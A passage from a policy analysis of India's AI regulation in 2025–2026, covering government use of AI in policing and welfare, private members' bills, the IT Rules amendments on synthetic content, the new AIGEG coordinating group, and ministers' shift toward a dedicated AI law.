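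Researchers could get better evidence from Indian companies that sell the same product at home and in the EU by comparing launch dates and compliance spending in the two markets, separately for small and large firms. They could also study Japan, whose AI statute relies on voluntary compliance, to find out whether having a law matters in itself or only its contents do.

### The government's own use of AI

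In a reply on 19 December 2025, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, assured the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted use of high-risk systems. He also said that they create no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

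The two statements are compatible for a bank, because the Reserve Bank can restrict what the bank does. They are much harder to reconcile for a police force or a welfare department, which has no comparable regulator, and Prasada did not say who would restrict them.

The critics are most persuasive on the government's own use of AI. Sinha thought the Committee had given facial recognition in public services "a wide berth" and that the government had chosen to regulate only deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject. IFF noted the absence of public registers of the algorithms that agencies use in welfare and policing, a right to a human alternative for essential services, and a tribunal for people whom algorithms have harmed. The Committee had praised New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which sets standards for government agencies, but did not propose a binding Indian equivalent. Mohanty already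 knew of the concern, because an activist had told him and Sahu in 2024 that the government's use of AI "requires immediate intervention".

Ministries' evidence to the parliamentary committee shows how far such uses have gone. According to ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026), India is developing a national police database that gives people risk scores based on their predicted behaviour. The Home Ministry described how security agencies collect material from social media and, in fraud and blackmail investigations, from public profiles on dating and matrimonial sites. It said they take only public information and concluded, "Hence, privacy is never violated." That conclusion is too hasty, because a person who posts a profile to find a spouse has not agreed to appear in a police file, and combining scattered public facts can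 reveal things that none of them reveals alone.

MeitY also told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that an attendance app in Assam had removed 400,000 "ghost students" from school rolls and saved money on meals, uniforms and textbooks. This is a clear success if the names were fictitious. But Samagra Vedika is a reason to ask how many belonged to real children, and the ministry gave no error rate.

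The critics want duties that bind officials, but a new law could just as easily give officials more power over everybody else. Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026) reported, for example, that shortly before the summit IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate criticised a binding rule that gives platforms three hours to disable unlawful synthetic content.

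This question is easier to settle than the other three because the government holds most of the facts. It could publish a list of its systems, with the legal authority for each, its error rate, and the number of people who had a decision reversed. Evidence that agencies have suspended faulty systems under existing law would support Prasada's case.

### What a law might contain

Pattanaik wrote in September 2026, after the IT ministry had come to accept the idea of a law. He wanted India to adopt the EU's method of setting duties according to risk, learn from Europe's mistakes, and build on India's own digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity and payments. His main demand was that the law hold the state to the same standard as business. In *India's AI Reckoning*, Tiwari (2026) recommended studying South Korea's comprehensive approach as well as the EU's, and wanted the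 law to protect workers.

Others made more specific requests. An article in The Sunday Guardian called for AI systems in areas such as credit, hiring, welfare and policing to log their inputs, outputs and model versions, so that a court could reconstruct a decision. This would directly address the problem of proof. IFF opposed live facial recognition in public spaces and caste-based profiling, and sought rights against discrimination that people could enforce against private companies. The lawyer Pavan Duggal told Murali Krishnan that a dedicated law should settle liability and also grant AI "conditional personality rights", an idea that goes well beyond the other critics' requests.

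The most detailed text is the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, which Bharti Pardhi, an MP from the governing BJP, introduced in the Lok Sabha on 5 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, including authorisation of services*. It is a private member's bill, meaning that it comes from an MP who is not a minister, and Parliament very rarely passes those. Bar and Bench's *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore* describes its main provisions:

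- An Ethics Committee, with members from government, industry, universities and civil society, would have to approve AI surveillance in advance.
- The same body would review systems for law enforcement, credit and employment before anyone deployed them.
- Developers would have to disclose their data sources and the reasons for decisions that affect individuals, conduct regular bias audits, and withdraw seriously biased systems until they had fixed them.
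- Anyone harmed could complain to the Ethics Committee, which could investigate and recommend penalties.
- Fines could reach 50 million rupees, and repeat offenders could face criminal liability.

The bill addresses several of the critics' objections, including the lack of audits and of anywhere to complain, but it has obvious weaknesses. The central government would set up the body that approves the government's own surveillance. The definition of AI covers any computer system capable of tasks that typically require human intelligence, which could include a lot of ordinary software. The ban on discrimination, as SCC Online's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025* summarises it, forbids decisions based solely on race, religion or gender, so a developer could try to escape it by adding another factor. It also does not mention caste.

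Other MPs have proposed narrower laws. Mausam Noor of the opposition Trinamool Congress introduced a bill in February 2025 on employees' rights when employers use AI (Thakur 2025, *AI to Deepfake, 50 Private Members' Bills Tabled in RS*). A bill on AI in healthcare and medical education followed in the Rajya Sabha in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence (Human Health and Medical Education) Regulation Act 2026*). Neither bill would have helped the widow in Hyderabad, but laws of this kind would fit the Committee's sector-by-sector approach more easily than a single AI act would.

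## How the government came to favour an AI law in 2026

At the launch of the Guidelines in November 2025, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said the government would act swiftly if the need for an AI law became urgent. In December the government adopted the Committee's finding against a cross-sector law, which Prasada told the Rajya Sabha was "in line with the overall approach of Government", according to the Press Information Bureau. Ten months later, Vaishnaw was telling audiences that India needed a law. In between, the ministry tightened the IT Rules and set up a group to coordinate AI policy.

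### Binding rules on synthetic content

MeitY published its draft rules on labelling AI-generated content on 22 October 2025, two weeks before it launched the Guidelines. It released the final amendment to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and the new duties took effect on 20 February, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video created or altered by computer that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. The definition therefore doesn't cover a chatbot's written answers. It also excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements, and good-faith educational or design work.

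The main duties are:

- Services that let users create or share synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to stop them from making or spreading unlawful material. They must also label synthetic content prominently and attach metadata or another identifier that shows which service produced it.
- Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answers by technical means, and label the content before publishing it.
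- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from the government or a court, and certain sensitive content, including deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent, within two hours.

A platform that neglects these duties can lose its immunity for what users post. The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, though press reports often describe it as a rule about AI content.

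Shortly before the February summit, Krishnan explained the changes in an interview with The Hindu that LexisNexis' *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026) reproduces. He justified the labels by saying that people have a right to know whether what they see is artificial. He said the old limits of 24 to 36 hours were too long because a post could do all its damage in that time, and in the ministry's experience most companies needed only an hour or two to comply. He also said that, after hearing from industry, the ministry had exempted special effects in films and automatic enhancements by phone cameras.

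Krishnan presented the amendment as an example of the Committee's approach. But the new duties apply to intermediaries, and it is unsettled whether a company that generates content counts as one. According to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the MP Manish Tewari asked about this in the summer of 2026, and Prasada replied that the answer depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply.

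The Calcutta High Court also left open whether ChatGPT is an intermediary. IndiaMART, an online marketplace, had asked the court to stop ChatGPT from leaving out links to its site. Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) reports that the court refused an interim order and suggested that ChatGPT might be closer to an "originator" of content than to a passive intermediary. The court said a firm answer would need technical and expert evidence. If courts eventually treat such tools as originators, some of those people use to make deepfakes could fall outside rules that MeitY wrote partly for them.

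On 30 March, MeitY proposed further changes, which it revised on 21 April. Labels on synthetic content would have to stay visible for as long as the content is displayed. Intermediaries would also have to follow MeitY's written advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk losing their immunity. An advisory could have this effect if MeitY stated its legal basis and which intermediaries it covered. This would give the ministry much more power than it had when it issued the March 2024 advisory. The changes were still a draft on 1 July, according to AZB & Partners.

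### A new coordinating group

During the February summit, Vaishnaw said "we need a stronger regulation on deepfakes", according to The Free Press Journal's *India in Talks With Social Media Platforms on Age-Based Restrictions* (2026). But at the closing press briefing he still praised India's existing techno-legal regulation, describing it as a template that had won international acclaim, according to Asianet Newsable's *India's techno-legal AI regulation a global benchmark* (2026).

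In March, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology recommended exploring a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* also describes a Digital India Act, the bill that had stalled after 2023, as "currently under formulation". MeitY had told the committee that existing laws, including the data protection rules and the new takedown deadlines, were sufficient, according to Singh (2026), in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law*.

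On 13 April 2026, MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) through an internal order, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*. According to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, the group carries out recommendations in the Guidelines and in the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy. The AIGEG is therefore the AIGG that the Committee proposed, renamed and with some important changes.

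MeitY made Vaishnaw the chair and the holder of Prasada's post the vice-chair. The Principal Scientific Adviser, whom the Committee had wanted to lead the body, is an ordinary member. The other seven members are the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the top civil servants of MeitY and the departments for telecoms, economic affairs, and science and technology. None represents a sectoral regulator, although the Committee had wanted several to take part. The omission is strange because the system relies on regulators to govern AI, but one of the group's tasks is to coordinate policy with them.

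The word "Economic" in the group's name reflects a wider mandate. The group must assess in advance how AI will affect jobs and plan for workers who lose them, which partly addresses Urvashi Aneja's complaint that the Committee had ignored job losses. It must also sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether the data, skills and laws are ready and whether workers can adjust. Its legal tasks are limited to studying emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend existing laws, and the order does not mention a new law.

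According to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026), senior officials soon said the group was expected to go further and push for a "unified legal framework" for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. The framework would apply to every company that offers AI services in India, limit what their products may do, and provide sandboxes for testing. One official said that India had rules for internet companies but that AI "presents a different set of challenges".

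The officials were anonymous and were describing what they expected the group to do, so this is weak evidence of a decision. A "legal framework" could also consist of rules under the IT Act rather than a new law. But the idea differs from the Committee's sector-by-sector approach because the framework would regulate AI companies directly, whatever sector their customers work in.

### The first official calls for a law

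In a June interview with the news agency PTI, Vaishnaw said "there is a requirement for a new law" because AI had created a very different world from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. He said the government was discussing the matter with industry and wanted innovation to continue while citizens stayed safe, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026). He could have meant a revived Digital India Act rather than a separate AI law.

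Krishnan was more specific at a cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July. He said the ministry had used the IT Rules and other existing laws to deal with concerns about AI, "but now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Officials could prepare a draft, but he could not comment on when it would come out, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

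Krishnan also denied that this was a reversal. He said he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and "it appears that the time is getting right". According to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026), he said existing law had been adequate for "our initial concerns", such as deepfakes and effects on workers, but new threats might require a new law. He does not identify those threats in the quoted remarks.

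On 9 July, Krishnan said the government would consult different groups and begin drafting, according to Nadkarni, who works on data protection at the software company Persistent Systems. In August, Nadkarni thought the law's form, scope and relationship to existing statutes were still undecided.

Regulators continued to act under their existing powers. On 24 June, the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on the models that banks and other financial firms use. According to Khaitan & Co's summary, a firm's board would have to approve a framework for managing the risks, and the firm would have to keep an inventory of its algorithms and have every model independently validated. Decisions made by AI would need human oversight and a "kill switch". Firms would have to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them switch to a human. A firm would be accountable for the results of every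 model it uses, including those it bought. The Committee's critics had asked for several of these protections, and the Reserve Bank could propose them without an AI law. But the guidance would not help anyone whose dispute is with an employer or a welfare office.

Other bodies issued advice on AI and cybersecurity. On 5 May the Securities and Exchange Board warned financial firms about tools such as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit flaws in software. It also set up a task force on the risk. On 25 May CERT-In advised organisations to patch critical flaws within hours and prepare for deepfake impersonation. AZB & Partners classifies both documents as advisory.

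### The promised consultation paper

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw said MeitY would publish a consultation paper within a month and that this would form the basis for regulation. He seems to have commissioned the paper on the spot, saying "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper". Krishnan had announced drafting work three months earlier, so officials may already have had material.

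Safety was to be the paper's most important subject, but it would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, other harms to users, and retraining for workers, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Vaishnaw argued that deepfakes were improving so fast that people found it increasingly hard to tell them from genuine recordings.

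He did not promise a large statute. He said the government had always maintained that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India also needed techno-legal solutions. He also said industry would have to take "the primary responsibility" for the risks. Aryan (2026) also reported, in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, a plan for ministries and state departments to take bids for AI projects only from companies on an approved list. This could help the government control the quality of what it buys, but it would not give citizens a way to challenge the results.

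At the NDTV World Summit in Delhi on 23 October, Vaishnaw said more plainly that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold" and that India should now have a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He said that human oversight should cover AI systems and their uses, and that the countries with the leading AI industries should agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He listed industries adopting AI quickly, including banking, insurance and manufacturing, but proposed no duties for them, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted. By then he was promising the consultation paper "in the coming weeks", without a date.

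The original deadline for the consultation paper passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay and linked it to global concerns over AI and encryption. MeitY's explanation gives no reason to think it has abandoned the law, but it is not clear which developments it meant or whether they have changed its plans.

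### New risks or a mistake in 2025?

Officials have given two reasons for wanting a law. The first, which Krishnan gave in July and Vaishnaw on 23 October, is that the risks have grown. This is compatible with the Committee's conclusion, which applied only to the risks of late 2025. If the risks have since become much worse, the government can support a law now and still believe it was right to wait.

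The second reason, which Vaishnaw gave in June, is that the IT Act belongs to another era. That was just as true in November 2025, when the Committee recommended amending the Act, and Chandrasekhar had made much the same point in 2023. It is hard to see why the Act's age would justify a new law in June but not seven months earlier. The ministry may have come to think amendments would not be enough, but Vaishnaw did not say so.

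In their reported remarks, neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan said the Committee had been wrong, and Krishnan said existing law had been adequate until then. But neither supported the claim that risks were growing with the figures on harm in India that the Committee had wanted. EconoTimes pointed out that Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change. He was concerned about deepfakes, but so was the Committee. Psychological harm is more clearly a new concern, since Aneja said the Committee had ignored it.

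The change may also be smaller than it seems, because Vaishnaw still wants techno-legal measures and still expects companies to do most of the work, as the Committee did. A short law that made some of the voluntary commitments compulsory would depart much less from the Guidelines than a general licensing system for AI models would.

### Progress on the action plan

MeitY has carried out the institutional part of the Committee's plan. Besides AIGEG, it set up a Technology and Policy Expert Committee in April, with members from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy (News On AIR, *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG*, 2026). MeitY's secretary chairs the new committee (Daily Excelsior, *Govt sets up committee for expert advisory support*) and also convenes AIGEG, the body it advises. This may help the outside experts'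 advice reach ministers, but it makes the experts less independent of the ministry.

There is less evidence of progress on the documents and data that the Committee wanted. AZB & Partners' list, updated on 1 July, has five entries under MeitY: the February amendment, the second draft amendment, the Guidelines, the January 2025 draft report and the March 2024 advisory. The list may be incomplete, and MeitY may have published more since then.

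| Step in the Committee's plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coordinating body | AIGEG, created on 13 April |
| Expert committee | Set up in April under MeitY's secretary |
| AI Safety Institute | Established; its work includes evaluation methods and risk-assessment frameworks |
| Indian risk framework | None among the MeitY documents listed on 1 July |
| Circular on the laws that apply to AI | None among the MeitY documents listed on 1 July |
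| Incident database | Not on the July list, which mainly covers legal documents |
| Compliance schedule | Suggested for August to November 2026, after the July list |
| Legal amendments | IT Rules amended in February; a second amendment in draft on 1 July |

The risk framework and the incident database matter most for the decision about a law because they were supposed to show which harms existing law was failing to prevent. MeitY has at least expanded the related research, from the eight responsible AI projects it had described to the Standing Committee to thirteen by late July, according to Nadkarni. One subject is how to assess the risks of AI.

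The DPDP Act has also moved forward, but slowly. The news agency ANI reported that Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha the government had notified the Act on 13 November 2025, eight days after it launched the Guidelines. The government gave companies 18 months to comply, until about 13 May 2027. In February, Krishnan said that the ministry was asking industry whether it could shorten this period, because firms were already prepared for many of the requirements, but that it had not yet shortened it. In August, the duties on children's data and parental consent had still not taken full effect, according to Nadkarni. Unless the government has since brought the date forward, companies training AI models will not face the Act's full requirements until a year and a half after the Committee relied on it.
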